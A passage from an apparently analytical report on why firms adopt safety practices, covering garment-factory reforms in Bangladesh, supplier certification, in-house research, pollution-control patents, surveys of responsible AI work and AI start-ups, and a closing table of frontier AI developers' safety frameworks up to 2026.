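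Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023), in *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, estimated the combined effect of everything that followed the collapse, which included voluntary audits, a higher minimum wage and buyers' new reluctance to use subcontractors. They used six rounds of Bangladesh's Labour Force Survey and a triple difference:

Effect = (G₁ − N₁) − (G₀ − N₀)

G is the change in an outcome for garment workers after Rana Plaza, and N is the change for other workers. The subscript 1 stands for the districts with the vast majority of export garment factories, and 0 for all others. Subtracting N₁ removes changes that affected all workers in the garment districts, such as a local boom. Subtracting the second bracket removes changes that affected garment workers across the country.

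Working conditions improved by 0.80 standard deviations and wages rose by about 10%. An earlier version, Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2020), *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers*, compared garment workers with workers in similar industries instead, and found an improvement of only 0.45 standard deviations. It also found that women's wages had fallen by about 20% three years after the collapse. Both methods show an improvement in conditions, but its size and the effect on wages depend on the comparison group.

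"Working conditions" also covers more than safety. The 2020 version combined sick leave, maternity leave, injuries, dangerous conditions and abuse in one index, so a factory could improve its score by granting sick leave without becoming safer. The survey asked about injuries, dangerous conditions and abuse only from 2013, so the index could include little information about them from before the collapse.

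### Why the retailers acted

Both studies show that conditions improved after buyers intervened, but neither measures why they did. After the collapse, some activists called for boycotts, while others urged brands to stay and help reform the industry. Retailers met campaign groups within a week. Nagashima (2024), in *Does international scrutiny improve workplace safety in the manufacturing sector?*, attributes the industry's voluntary reforms to public policy as well as pressure from consumer countries. An earlier abstract of *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* refers to the demands of Western "stakeholders", a term that includes many people besides shoppers.

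Legal risk seems to have affected what the retailers promised more than whether they made promises. European buyers signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety, an agreement with trade unions that allowed legally binding arbitration against companies that broke it. Several American retailers refused to sign because of the unions' role and the arbitration clause. They then founded the Alliance, accepting the cost of policing their suppliers but not the risk of being taken to court for doing it badly.

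This suggests that retailers acted mainly to protect their reputations, and that shoppers were only one of the audiences that mattered to them. It remains an inference, because nobody randomly assigned which retailers faced angry customers. Another reason the law was necessary is that it gave the Alliance a ready-made standard to enforce.

Consumer campaigns can also work through governments. Harrison and Scorse (2010), whose study Boudreau summarises, found that campaigns against Nike, Adidas and Reebok led the Indonesian government to raise minimum wages. Wages rose substantially, with some costs to firms but no significant effect on employment. A survey of Indonesian factories would probably have recorded regulation as the cause of the increase.

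### Certificates that customers require

Buyers with thousands of suppliers can't monitor each one as closely as the Alliance did, so many ask for a certificate instead. ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management systems. To be certified, a firm must set environmental goals, assign responsibility for them and review its progress, and an outside auditor checks that it does. The standard does not set a limit on emissions.

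In 1999, Ford and General Motors told their suppliers to obtain certification to ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, within a few years. Governments also set requirements for their suppliers. Since 2014, the British government has required Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic protection against cyberattacks, from suppliers bidding for certain contracts that involve sensitive or personal information.

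When a car maker requires its suppliers to be certified, some almost certainly get certified because of it, since they can't win the contract otherwise. Estimating how many is harder, because some would have done it anyway. A researcher could compare the car maker's suppliers with similar firms that sell to other industries, before and after the announcement. If certification rose from 10% to 60% among the suppliers and from 10% to 25% among the others, the requirement would account for about 35 percentage points of the suppliers' increase.

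Getting certified may or may not make a firm safer. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution, and reported in 2005 that those with ISO 14001 certification reduced their emissions more than those without. They tried to correct for the possibility that cleaner firms were more likely to seek certification. But firms that volunteer for a certificate may use it differently from firms that need one to keep a customer, and averaging the two groups together could hide the difference.

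In the Bangladesh experiment, 36 treated factories had joined the programme by the second visit. The committees at 13 of them had never carried out a risk assessment, although the Alliance's records showed one for each. In a couple of cases the factory had falsified the record, and in a few others managers had done the assessment without the committee. This happened under unusually close supervision, with phone calls and site visits, so an annual audit may well miss more.

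The type of check therefore matters. A firm can obtain the basic Cyber Essentials certificate by answering a questionnaire that an assessor reviews, while Cyber Essentials Plus, the higher level, includes technical tests of the firm's systems. A purchaser chooses how much evidence of a supplier's security it wants when it decides which certificates to accept. Certificates can also benefit some people and not others. The 2020 paper by Bossavie and colleagues cites research on Costa Rica in which fair trade certification helped coffee farmers but did not help unskilled ones.

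### Demand that works against safety

Customers also want low prices, fast delivery and products that are easy to use, and these wishes can conflict with safety. American cars of the 1974 model year had to have a device that kept the engine from starting until the people in front fastened their seat belts. Drivers hated it, and Congress abolished the requirement within the year.

According to the 2020 paper, buyers who demanded safer factories in Bangladesh often pressed them to lower their prices at the same time, and the factories mostly paid for the safety improvements themselves. Some raised their workers' production targets to cover the cost, and others closed. Large factories had long passed work to small subcontractors to keep costs down and meet deadlines. By one estimate cited in the paper, 54% of the country's garment factories in 2015 were unregistered, indirect suppliers, where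 industry experts generally consider conditions worse.

The R in the decision rule can therefore be negative. Suppose a factory would gain orders worth €20,000 in profit by passing a safety audit. To pass, it must keep its aisles clear of stock, which slows production and makes it lose rush orders worth €35,000 in profit. Passing the audit would leave the factory €15,000 worse off, even though its customers reward safety.

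A survey that asks only about demand for safer products will record the €20,000 and miss the €35,000. This can distort the comparison between firms as well. Suppose demand for safety raises the probability of adoption by 10 percentage points, while tight deadlines lower it by 15. If 60% of firms with safety-minded customers face tight deadlines, compared with 20% of other firms, the measured effect of demand for safety is

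10 − 15 × (0.60 − 0.20) = 4 points

If customers care about both safety and speed, a researcher might wrongly conclude from a survey that they hardly care about safety. The same survey would overstate how much customers care about safety if the safety-minded ones were instead more patient than others.

The question can also miss demand that favours safety. Clausen and Loew's case studies of German and American companies, *Fallstudien zu CSR und Innovation* (2009), found that buyers of energy technology had always treated energy efficiency as an ordinary mark of quality. A turbine maker might therefore report no demand for "eco-friendly" products even though its customers insist on fuel-efficient turbines. The European Commission's consultants expected firms to see market trends as a whole and struggle to separate one influence from another.

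More concrete questions would make customer demand easier to measure. Researchers could ask every firm, including those that adopted no safety practices, what its largest customer required on safety, price and delivery time in its last contract, and whether the firm had ever lost an order over any of them. A manager can answer these questions from the firm's files, without deciding which of the customer's wishes counted as demand for safety.

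## In-house research as a driver

Regulators and customers give firms reasons to adopt safety practices, but they usually leave firms to work out how. Firms can do this through their own research. The contribution of in-house research is hard to measure because firms often start it in response to a rule or a customer, and because most of it is unrelated to safety.

### From the laboratory to the factory

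Research most obviously lowers C in the decision rule, as when the metal shop's engineers designed a guard that didn't slow the press.

Research can also reveal a hazard. A paint maker that tests its solvents may learn that one of them damages workers' nerves. The owner then expects more injury claims and perhaps a penalty, so the estimates of S and P rise even though the solvent is no more dangerous than before.

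Research also helps a firm recognize and use knowledge from outside, and it may produce a method that rivals copy or regulators require. Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959 and let other car makers use the design. Many governments later made such belts compulsory, so most of the people the belt protected were in other makers' cars. A survey of car makers today would find no link between researching seat belts and fitting them, because every maker fits them.

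### Absorptive capacity

Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects. In one of their examples, from psychology, students who knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than students who had never programmed, partly because they understood the underlying concepts.

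Research produces new knowledge and also helps a firm use knowledge developed elsewhere. A chemist who has worked on coatings for years can read about a water-based substitute and judge whether it would work in the company's factory. Hiring a consultant is only a partial solution, because the consultant may know the chemistry but not the plant. Cohen and Levinthal cite evidence that new technical staff take considerable time to become useful in developing products and processes. Firms can also build this ability to use outside knowledge, called absorptive capacity, without a laboratory, through experience in production or by sending staff for advanced training.

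A firm's own research matters most when outside knowledge is hard to use, either because it is complex or because it wasn't developed with the firm's needs in mind. If anyone could use the knowledge without special expertise, research would add nothing to the firm's absorptive capacity. Research should therefore make little difference to whether a shop buys a machine guard that comes with fitting instructions, and much more to whether a chemical plant redesigns a reaction to avoid a toxic ingredient.

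A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never catch up, a problem Cohen and Levinthal call lockout. The firm no longer recognises which discoveries matter, so it sees no reason to invest, and the cost of catching up keeps rising. A company that closed its toxicology department, for example, might not notice new findings about a hazard in its own products. Regulation could help, because an inspector can tell the company about the hazard. This application to safety extends the theory, which Cohen and Levinthal tested on firms' overall research spending in different industries.

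Some evidence suggests that firms combine inside and outside knowledge in eco-innovation, rather than simply replacing one with the other. Belin and colleagues cite a study by Rennings and Rammer (2009) of German firms that had found ways to use less energy or other resources. These firms drew more often than other innovators on suppliers, competitors and universities, and they also relied more on internal sources.

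### Conflicting results from surveys

*Determinants of Environmental Innovation* (Horbach, 2006), a working paper that became a widely cited article in 2008, used two German panels: the Mannheim panel described earlier and a survey of workplaces by the Institute for Employment Research (IAB). In both, firms that built up their knowledge through research or further training were more likely to introduce environmental innovations. In the Mannheim panel, firms that had innovated were also more likely to innovate again. Accumulated knowledge could explain this, but so could some firms having enterprising managers year after year.

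Belin and colleagues, however, found that research had almost no effect in Germany and a negative effect in France. The disagreement has at least three possible explanations.

Surveys usually record whether a firm does research, but not its purpose. Belin and colleagues cite an American survey by Scott (2003) in which manufacturers devoted an average of 24% of their research to the environmental performance of their products or processes. The survey covered firms' responses to rules on hazardous air pollutants, so the share is probably lower in cleaner industries.

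Suppose a quarter of the firms with laboratories do some safety research, which makes them 20 percentage points more likely to adopt a practice. If the other laboratories have no effect, a comparison of firms with and without research will show a difference of only

0.25 × 20 = 5 points

The difference could even be negative. If laboratories that work only on new products keep engineers too busy to improve the factory, and this lowers adoption by 8 points in those firms, the result is

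0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 8 = −1 point

General research is a better measure of environmental research for some firms than for others. According to Rave and colleagues, Horbach's analysis of the IAB panel concerned suppliers of environmental goods and services. A company that sells water filters is doing environmental research whenever it tries to improve its product. This may help explain the positive result in that panel, but not the one in the Mannheim panel, which covers many other industries. Asking firms to divide their research by purpose would help, although some projects have several purposes, such as developing a burner that uses less fuel and therefore pollutes less. Researchers who study AI developers face a similar problem, since only part of those companies' research concerns safety.

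A second explanation is that many firms buy safety practices ready-made. Leitner found that in European countries that were catching up in eco-innovation, research had a relatively weak effect, while investment in machinery, equipment, software and buildings had a strong effect. Firms that can buy a cleaner machine from abroad may have little need for research, although Leitner attributes the weak effect to inefficiency and a lack of innovative capability.

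The effects of subsidies in Germany also fit this explanation. Horbach and Rammer found that research subsidies were important for reducing carbon dioxide emissions from production, whereas regional subsidies and general support for industry were important for replacing fossil fuels with renewables. A factory can buy solar panels ready-made, but it may have to do development work to reduce emissions from its own kiln. However, firms that had already planned such work were probably more likely to apply for research subsidies.

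The choice of comparison group is a better explanation for the negative estimate for France than the purchase of ready-made equipment, which can't explain it because Belin and colleagues' data left out processes that firms had adopted from others. As shown earlier, comparing eco-innovators only with other innovators can hide the effect of research. Horbach's results for firm size show a similar pattern. Rave and colleagues report that environmental innovators in the Mannheim panel tended to be larger than firms that did not innovate, but no larger than other innovators.

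Research probably makes firms more innovative in general, while other drivers have more influence on whether their innovations improve safety. If so, a general research subsidy would make some factories safer but would mostly lead to new products unrelated to safety.

### Research that other drivers cause

A regulation may lead a firm to start research, so treating the two as rival drivers can be misleading. As described earlier, regulation and the prospect of cost savings both encouraged environmental research among British firms. A customer can also prompt research by asking for a product without a certain chemical when nobody yet knows how to make one.

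The total effect of a rule on adoption then has two parts:

Total effect = direct effect + (effect on research × effect of research on adoption)

Suppose 1,000 firms are subject to a safety rule and 1,000 similar firms are not. The rule raises the share of firms doing safety research from 20% to 60%.

| | Firms with research | Adopters among them | Firms without research | Adopters among them | All adopters |
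|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 200 | 70 (35%) | 800 | 80 (10%) | 150 (15%) |
| Rule | 600 | 300 (50%) | 400 | 100 (25%) | 400 (40%) |

The rule raises adoption from 15% to 40%, or by 25 percentage points. Among firms with research, the difference is only 15 points (50% against 35%), and it is also 15 points among firms without research (25% against 10%). Research itself raises adoption by 25 points, with or without the rule. The formula therefore gives

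15 + (0.40 × 25) = 25 points

Controlling for in-house research means comparing only firms that are alike in this respect, which gives an effect of 15 points for regulation. This leaves out the 10 points that regulation added through its effect on research. The same model gives an effect of 25 points for research, so research looks much more important than regulation, although introducing the rule also raised adoption by 25 points in total.

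Controlling for research can cause a further error if some managers are keener on safety than others. Without a rule, mostly keen managers start safety research, but under a rule many ordinary managers start it too. Among firms that do research, those under the rule therefore have less keen managers on average, which makes the rule look less effective than it is. Even assigning the rule at random would not prevent this, because firms would still choose whether to do research.

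Whether to control for research depends on the question. A government that wants to know how many more firms would adopt a practice under a new rule needs the rule's total effect, so the model should leave out any research the rule caused. It can still include research that firms did before they expected the rule. Separating the rule's direct effect from its effect through research requires stronger assumptions, including that no unmeasured factor affects both research and adoption. The formula also becomes more complicated if research works only in combination with regulation, as in the invented metal shop.

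### Evidence from patents

Researchers can use patents to examine whether regulation causes research, because patents are dated and describe the invention. The evidence that it does is weak when researchers count every kind of invention. Rave and colleagues describe a study of American manufacturing by Jaffe and Palmer (1997), which found that research spending rose after pollution-control costs rose, but found no increase in patents. The study included all research and all patents, not only those related to the environment.

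Studies of a single technology give clearer evidence. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) used several methods to study sulphur dioxide controls for power plants. It found that both actual and anticipated regulation stimulated invention, and that regulation did more than public research spending. The strictness of the rules also influenced which technologies inventors pursued.

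Nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and acid rain, allow a comparison between countries because Japan and Germany set strict limits on them long before the United States did. A coal-fired power plant can reduce these emissions by 30–40% by changing how its boilers burn coal, or it can treat the exhaust gas after combustion. The most effective treatment uses ammonia and a catalyst and removes as much as 80–90%, but it costs more.

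Popp (2009), in *Exploring Links Between Innovation and Diffusion*, counted American patents for both technologies, including those granted to foreign inventors. Foreign inventors' patents for exhaust treatment peaked in the mid-1970s, after Japan introduced its limits, and again in the mid-1980s, after Germany did. American inventors began to develop their own versions after the United States tightened its law in 1990, but foreign inventors hardly responded to it. This timing is good evidence that regulation caused the research, since general progress in chemistry would probably have made inventors everywhere more active at about the same time.

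To find out whether the inventions led to adoption, Popp followed 996 American boilers from 1990 to 2003 and calculated a stock of knowledge for each technology:

Knowledge this year = sum over past years of e^(−0.1s) × (1 − e^(−0.25(s + 1))) × patents applied for s years ago

The first term reduces the weight of old patents, and the second allows for the time it takes to turn an idea into equipment. A patent's weight is 0.22 in its first year, peaks at 0.48 after four years and falls to 0.13 after twenty.

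In the simplest model, 10% more knowledge about combustion made a boiler without the technology 91% more likely to be fitted with it in a given year. New knowledge raised this likelihood by an average of 40–50% a year, depending on the model. A limit on emissions per unit of fuel raised it about fivefold.

The estimate for regulation is much more reliable than the one for knowledge. When Popp assumed that patents became useful and then obsolete more quickly, the average yearly effect of knowledge fell to between 6% and 15%. When he assumed that both happened slowly, it rose to between 86% and 121%. The other results barely changed. The stock of knowledge was also the same for every boiler in a given year, so anything else that changed nationwide could have affected its estimated effect.

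Too few plants had adopted exhaust treatment to give a precise estimate. An earlier working paper with the same title, *Exploring Links Between Innovation and Diffusion*, had found that technological advances were important for adopting exhaust treatment, but the published article found them less important for it than for changes to combustion.

The decomposition applies here too, because American rules had caused some of the American patents. To account for this, Popp predicted the number of American patents from emission standards, the periods in which different rules applied, earlier foreign patents and a time trend. This corrects the estimated effect of knowledge, but the estimated effect of regulation still leaves out adoption that occurred because regulation had led to better technology. Comparing regulated and unregulated boilers would miss much of this indirect effect even without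 controlling for knowledge, since a power plant in one state can buy equipment developed in response to another state's rules.

However, most of the inventors worked for makers of pollution control equipment, not for power companies. The study therefore supports the view that regulation led to research, and research to adoption, in the industry as a whole, but it does not show that a power company needed its own research. A company's own experience did help, as each boiler it had already modified made it 3% more likely to modify another. This fits the idea that firms can build absorptive capacity through production.

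### Waiting for something better

Research can also delay adoption. Suppose a factory can install a filter now for €100,000, or next year for €85,000 because its engineers are close to a cheaper design. The filter would save €10,000 in materials during the year. Waiting loses the €10,000 but saves €15,000, so the factory waits. It may do the same next year if the engineers are still making progress. If a rule added an expected penalty of €20,000 a year for operating without the filter, waiting would cost €30,000 to save €15,000, and the factory would install the filter now.

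There is some evidence that power companies waited in this way. In the model with both combustion modification and exhaust treatment, Popp found that companies were about 15% less likely to modify a boiler's combustion in a year when knowledge about combustion was growing 10% faster than average. They were also less likely to do so when the competing technology, exhaust treatment, was progressing faster. But the effect did not appear in the simpler model, and faster progress in exhaust treatment went with more adoption of exhaust treatment.

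### Research that nobody uses

A working technology can go unused for a long time. Inventors developed exhaust treatment for Japanese and German plants, but American plants did not start using it until the early 1990s. By 2003, it was installed on a third of boilers in the north-eastern states that had agreed on especially strict limits, 13% in other eastern states that had to cut their emissions under a federal programme, and 2.5% in the rest of the country.

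Plants in the north-eastern states learned in 1994 that the strict limits would begin in 1999. Popp finds that between those years they were already seven to fourteen times more likely to adopt exhaust treatment, and concludes that even an advanced technology will not spread without regulatory incentives. This is stronger evidence for the effect of expected rules than the German surveys provide, perhaps because the plants knew both the limit and the date. But exhaust treatment does nothing for a power company except reduce emissions, and Popp notes that energy-saving technology may spread partly without regulation.

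The prospect of regulation can also determine whether a firm finishes its research. In the late 1970s, the chemical company DuPont was looking for substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants and spray-can gases that damage the ozone layer. It cut this research sharply in the early 1980s, when stricter American rules seemed unlikely and the substitutes looked considerably more expensive. It expanded the research again in 1986, as an international agreement became more likely. A survey a few years later might have credited the substitutes to in-house research, even though DuPont had largely stopped that research when regulation seemed unlikely.

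A firm may also fail to act on knowledge of a hazard because it is better off if nobody else finds out. In 2005, DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million in civil penalties to settle allegations by the US Environmental Protection Agency that it had withheld information about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon. The information included evidence from 1981 that the chemical had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus. DuPont did not admit liability. A duty to report such findings makes them harder to ignore, but it can also discourage a firm from looking for hazards, since a company that never tests its workers' blood has no results to report. Requiring the tests too would remove this incentive to avoid testing.

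## Evidence from the many firms that build or use AI

Thousands of firms build AI-based products or use them in their own work, so researchers can study them with ordinary surveys. Few are frontier developers, which train general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. A frontier developer may test whether its model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. A firm that sells software for screening job applicants has different concerns, such as whether the software rejects women more often than equally qualified men.

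Its safety practices might include testing for this kind of bias, documenting the data it used to train the software and monitoring complaints after launch. The industry calls this responsible AI work, a term that also covers privacy and explaining how a model reaches its results. Many firms can do only part of this work themselves. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) write in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* that a firm building on another company's model may know little about how it was designed, and the model's developer may have no data on the firm's users.

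### The arguments that practitioners use

Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 empirical studies of responsible AI work, published between 2019 and August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and 28 used surveys. Only two included controlled experiments. These studies can therefore describe the work in detail, but they provide much less evidence about what causes firms to do it.

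Practitioners in these studies described four main ways to persuade their teams or managers to support the work:

- making it less effort;
- pointing to long-term profit and the company's reputation;
- showing that business customers or users want it;
- citing regulations that exist or may be coming.

All four fit the decision rule. Less effort means a lower C, and profit and reputation can affect either R or S. The list omits in-house research, as did the German questionnaire on eco-innovation, but such research may matter by changing the effort required. More than 120 of the studies found that even people assigned to responsible AI work often lacked the expertise for it.

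Microsoft, IBM and Google, for example, have released free tools for testing models for bias, and firms have used them more since about 2023. But several studies found that practitioners did not understand the differences between the tools' measures of fairness. In one study, some participants tried to remove bias by deleting people's sex from the data, although a model can often infer it from other information. These firms had easy access to the tools but lacked the in-house knowledge, or absorptive capacity, to use them well.

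The review also cites two recent studies in which teams found it easier to get support for making models explainable once customers had asked for it. European practitioners often said they had learned about privacy from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Privacy also ranked first in the surveys that asked practitioners to compare their concerns. The law may have drawn their attention to privacy, but they may also rank it highly because users care about it.

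An argument that practitioners use to persuade managers does not necessarily cause adoption. Suppose 80 teams ask to test their products for bias because a law is coming, and managers approve 20 of the requests. Another 20 teams say that a customer wants the tests, and managers approve 10. Researchers who interviewed the successful teams would hear about the law twice as often as about customers, even though requests that cited a customer were twice as likely to be approved (50% against 25%).

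Even the success rates would not establish what drives firms to adopt safety practices. A team can cite a customer's request only if it has received one, and firms with such customers may differ from the rest in other ways. A manager may approve the tests for a reason the team never hears about, such as a warning from the company's lawyers. Interviews also tend to miss firms where nobody does this work.

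More than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies put developing and releasing products ahead of responsible AI work. Practitioners described small teams, short deadlines and resistance from leaders when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups found it even harder to make room for this work. The count doesn't show what share of firms have this problem, and people in most departments would probably say that their work deserves more money. Still, the complaint has persisted from the earliest studies to the latest, even as companies have created specialised jobs and formal policies.

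Formal policies do not always change what firms do. A few studies found that firms in finance, healthcare and human resources, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already applied, often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned it to anyone with the right expertise. Deng and colleagues warn that vague rules can encourage this "symbolic compliance". They also find that companies often write policies and hire staff because they expect regulation, before anyone enforces a rule, but most of the evidence for this comes from practitioners' accounts.

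Most of the studies in the review concern older kinds of AI that make predictions or classify data, not generative models, and only nine included participants from Asia. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, part of a company that sells AI and publishes tools for responsible AI work. This does not make the findings wrong, and the review's emphasis on companies' failure to fund the work is unfavorable to the industry.

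Larger surveys do not necessarily show why firms adopt safety practices either. *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries, including managers, developers and privacy specialists, about their knowledge and practice of AI ethics. It found that familiarity with ethical principles, government initiatives and ways to reduce risk varied by role and region. But a developer may know the principles well and still work for a firm that ignores them.

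A University of Maryland survey has a similar limitation. Architecture & Governance's *U.S. Business Leaders Address AI Impact and Regulation Sentiments in Recent Survey* reports that Kislaya Prasad, a research professor at the university, questioned 885 American executives and middle managers about AI use and regulation. Respondents expressed both support and concern. Their opinions can help a government predict how executives will receive a new law, but they don't establish what firms will do, because executives may obey a rule they dislike or fail to act on one they support.

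### Which start-ups adopt ethical principles

*Ethical AI development* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022) compared AI start-ups that had adopted ethical principles with those that had not. The survey ran from January to March 2021 and received 225 responses, a response rate of 6%, of which 160 could be used in the main analysis. Of those 160 firms, 58% said they had a set of ethical AI principles, although hardly any law apart from privacy rules dealt with AI ethics at the time.

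Writing down principles takes little effort, so the researchers also asked what the principles had led firms to do. Of the 93 firms with principles, 37 had turned down business, 33 had stopped using some of their training data and 10 had dismissed an employee. More than half had taken at least one of these steps. The respondents themselves attributed the steps to their principles, but Bessen and colleagues acknowledge that some might have happened anyway.

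Start-ups that shared data with an established technology firm were 23 percentage points more likely to have principles, and those with experience of the GDPR were 24 points more likely. Because the sample was small, either figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 40 points. The researchers tested the two factors in separate models, so if start-ups that shared data also tended to have GDPR experience, each estimate includes part of the other factor's effect.

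The GDPR result suggests that a regulation can encourage practices it does not require. When a start-up hires someone to comply with privacy law, that person learns what data it holds and where the data came from. The same person can then examine the data for bias, which lowers the cost of the additional practice, C.

Another explanation is that conscientious founders may be more likely both to take privacy law seriously and to write ethical principles. The researchers measured GDPR experience by how a start-up responded to the law, counting those that had created a job or moved resources to manage compliance, or had deleted data to comply. About 58% of the European start-ups had principles, compared with 61% of those in North America, so being based where the law originated made no visible difference. But this comparison is a weak check because many firms outside Europe follow the GDPR too.

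The link with technology partners could reflect a kind of demand. A large firm that supplies data to a start-up can ask it to adopt ethical principles in return, because a scandal over misuse of the data would harm the large firm's reputation. A start-up that refused would risk losing access to the data rather than a sale. The partner may instead teach the start-up how to do the work, or prefer to share data with start-ups that already have principles. Bessen and colleagues say they cannot rule out this last possibility.

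Start-ups with technology partners were also more likely to have acted on their principles. They were 23 percentage points more likely to have turned down business and 15 points more likely to have dropped training data. GDPR experience was associated with an 18-point higher chance of dropping data. However, only firms with principles answered these questions, and the published averages count all others as having taken none of the steps. On that basis, having principles more often would by itself account for about 8 of the 15 points for dropping data:

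0.23 × (33 / 93) = 0.08

The rest would have to come from partnered start-ups acting on their principles more often.

The study's results on funding are less clear than its abstract suggests, and they do not show that well-funded start-ups generally adopted principles more often. According to the abstract, start-ups with earlier funding from institutional investors were more likely to have principles. On its own, institutional funding was associated with a 25-point lower likelihood. The positive result comes from an interaction term for start-ups that had both institutional funding and funding received before the end of 2019. That term was 37 points, but in the same model early funding was associated with a 47-point lower likelihood.

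The researchers tried to correct for non-response with a Heckman selection model and weighted the sample to make firms with and without principles more alike in size, age and location. The two main estimates barely changed. But the response model used only age and location, so it could not correct for founders who answered because they cared about ethics. This bias probably raised the 58% figure more than it distorted the links with partners and the GDPR.

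*The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022), a conference version of the study, reports that start-ups with AI principles were also more likely to seek expert advice, look for more diverse training data and train employees to recognise unconscious bias. The principles may not have caused these other practices.

*The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (Impink, 2024), a later presentation by one of the three researchers, covers a larger sample, with 376 responses from 4,593 start-ups. The share with principles was almost the same, at 59%, and principles were again more common among start-ups that shared data with a technology firm. Some start-ups may have answered both surveys, so the second result may not independently confirm the first. About 48% of the start-ups shared data with a technology firm, but only 15% did so with Amazon,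 Google or Microsoft, so the result concerns technology firms in general more than those three.

Impink also looked at whether investors rewarded ethical behaviour. Having principles was not associated with more funding, but dropping data, turning down business and hiring minority programmers were. Investors may reward actions that require a sacrifice but not policies that any firm could easily write. Alternatively, the start-ups that could afford to turn down business may already have been doing well and would have attracted investors anyway. If investors do reward such actions, they give firms another reason to adopt safety practices.

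### Telling managers about regulation

Experiments on expected rules are difficult. Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019) partly solved this problem in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* by varying what managers had just read. In August 2019, they recruited 1,245 American managers through an online survey company, all from healthcare, retail or transport businesses with at least 50 employees.

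Every manager first read that early adopters of AI were beginning to benefit from it. The control group then read that managers would need to think about transparency, bias, safety and privacy, with no mention of regulation. The others read one of four notices, chosen at random:

- **A proposed law:** the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in Congress, would make firms disclose how they used AI and report its effects on safety, fairness and privacy to a government agency.
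- **The industry's regulator:** healthcare managers read about plans to approve AI products before sale, and retail managers about likely duties to assess and disclose their effects. Transport managers read that their regulator wanted to remove unnecessary barriers and issue voluntary guidance.
- **Existing law:** firms could already be liable for negligent use of AI or for using it to make discriminatory employment decisions.
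- **A privacy law:** California would soon require firms to disclose how they used and stored personal data.

Managers then rated the importance of several ethical issues and said how many business processes, up to ten, they would adopt AI in the following year. The average was 3.4 processes. The table shows how each group differed from the control group. Asterisks mark differences significant at the 5% level.

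| Notice | Importance of safety (probit score) | Processes that would use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed law | +0.24* | −0.55* |
| Industry's regulator | +0.30* | −0.39 |
| Existing law | +0.25* | −0.62* |
| Privacy law | +0.19* | −0.44* |

All four notices made managers consider safety more important. The scores imply that between 58% and 62% of managers in the groups that read them were more concerned about safety than the median manager in the control group. This effect is moderate, but the control group had also just read about safety, so the notices probably did more than bring up the subject. The notices affected concern about other issues less consistently. For example, only the notices on existing law and privacy law clearly raised concern about privacy, and none clearly changed concern about layoffs.

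The proposed law also reduced the number of processes in which managers planned to use AI, by about 16% of the average. The reduction occurred mainly in firms with annual revenue below $10 million. Lee and colleagues conclude that regulation by an industry's own agency discourages AI less than a general law does, but the difference between the two estimates is small compared with their margins of error. The agency notices also differed from the proposed law in more than scope, since the one for transport promised lighter rules.

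The notice about existing law is the most informative for the decision rule. It did not change these firms' legal duties, yet managers who read it planned to use AI in fewer processes. Either they had not known that the law applied to AI or they had not been thinking about it. P therefore depends on the penalty managers have in mind as well as on the law, and a regulator might increase P just by writing to firms about rules already in force.

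The study's main weakness is that it measured managers' stated intentions rather than their conduct. The survey took about seven minutes on average, and managers could rate safety as very important without having to act on it. Some may have given the answer that seemed expected after the notice. Two months later, the researchers issued a revised version of *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?* that attributed several of the effects to "information about" regulation rather than to regulation itself. The title of the journal version, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), has the same emphasis. In their Brookings summary, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?*, the researchers state that the findings concern intent, not actual behaviour.

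The experiment also took place before generative AI came into wide use and before the EU passed its AI Act. Managers now know more about AI and its regulation, so a short notice might affect them less. A regulator could run a stronger test by sending letters about an existing rule to randomly chosen firms and checking a year later which firms had tested their systems.

Another limitation is that the managers did not say whether they would adopt any particular safeguard. The closest question was how they would divide a budget for AI. The notice about the proposed law raised the share for developing an AI strategy by 3 percentage points, from an average of about 15%, and managers planned to spend less on training employees and buying AI software. Lee and colleagues interpret this as regulation inducing firms to "think". A strategy could include tests for bias, but it could equally be a plan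 to keep AI out of any process the law covers.

Firms can reduce the risks of AI by not using it, but this can make surveys of safeguards misleading. Suppose 100 firms use AI and 40 of them test it for bias. A new law requires the tests, and 20 of the other 60 firms stop using AI instead of testing it. The share of AI users that test for bias then rises from 40% to 50%, although no firm has started testing. Someone who surveyed only firms that use AI could wrongly conclude that the law had led more of them to test. To avoid this mistake, researchers would have to follow the same firms over time, including those that gave up AI.

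## What frontier AI developers have adopted, and why

About a dozen companies build frontier AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The companies announce many of their safety practices, so researchers can order the announcements by date and check what happened shortly before each one.

The table covers four practices: publishing a safety framework, letting outsiders evaluate the company or its models, monitoring models' reasoning and actions, and pausing training or release. It lists only the main steps developers took up to December 2026.

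| Practice | Date | Developer | Step | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Sept 2023 | Anthropic | Publishes the first framework | Outside evaluators' proposal; no law |
| Framework | Dec 2023 | OpenAI | Publishes a trial version | Anthropic's framework; no law |
| Framework | May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Publishes a framework | Both rivals' frameworks; Seoul summit days away |
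| Framework | Feb 2025 | Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Publish frameworks | Promise in Seoul to publish by this month |
| Framework | Feb 2026 | Anthropic | Drops its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | California law in force since January; close competition |
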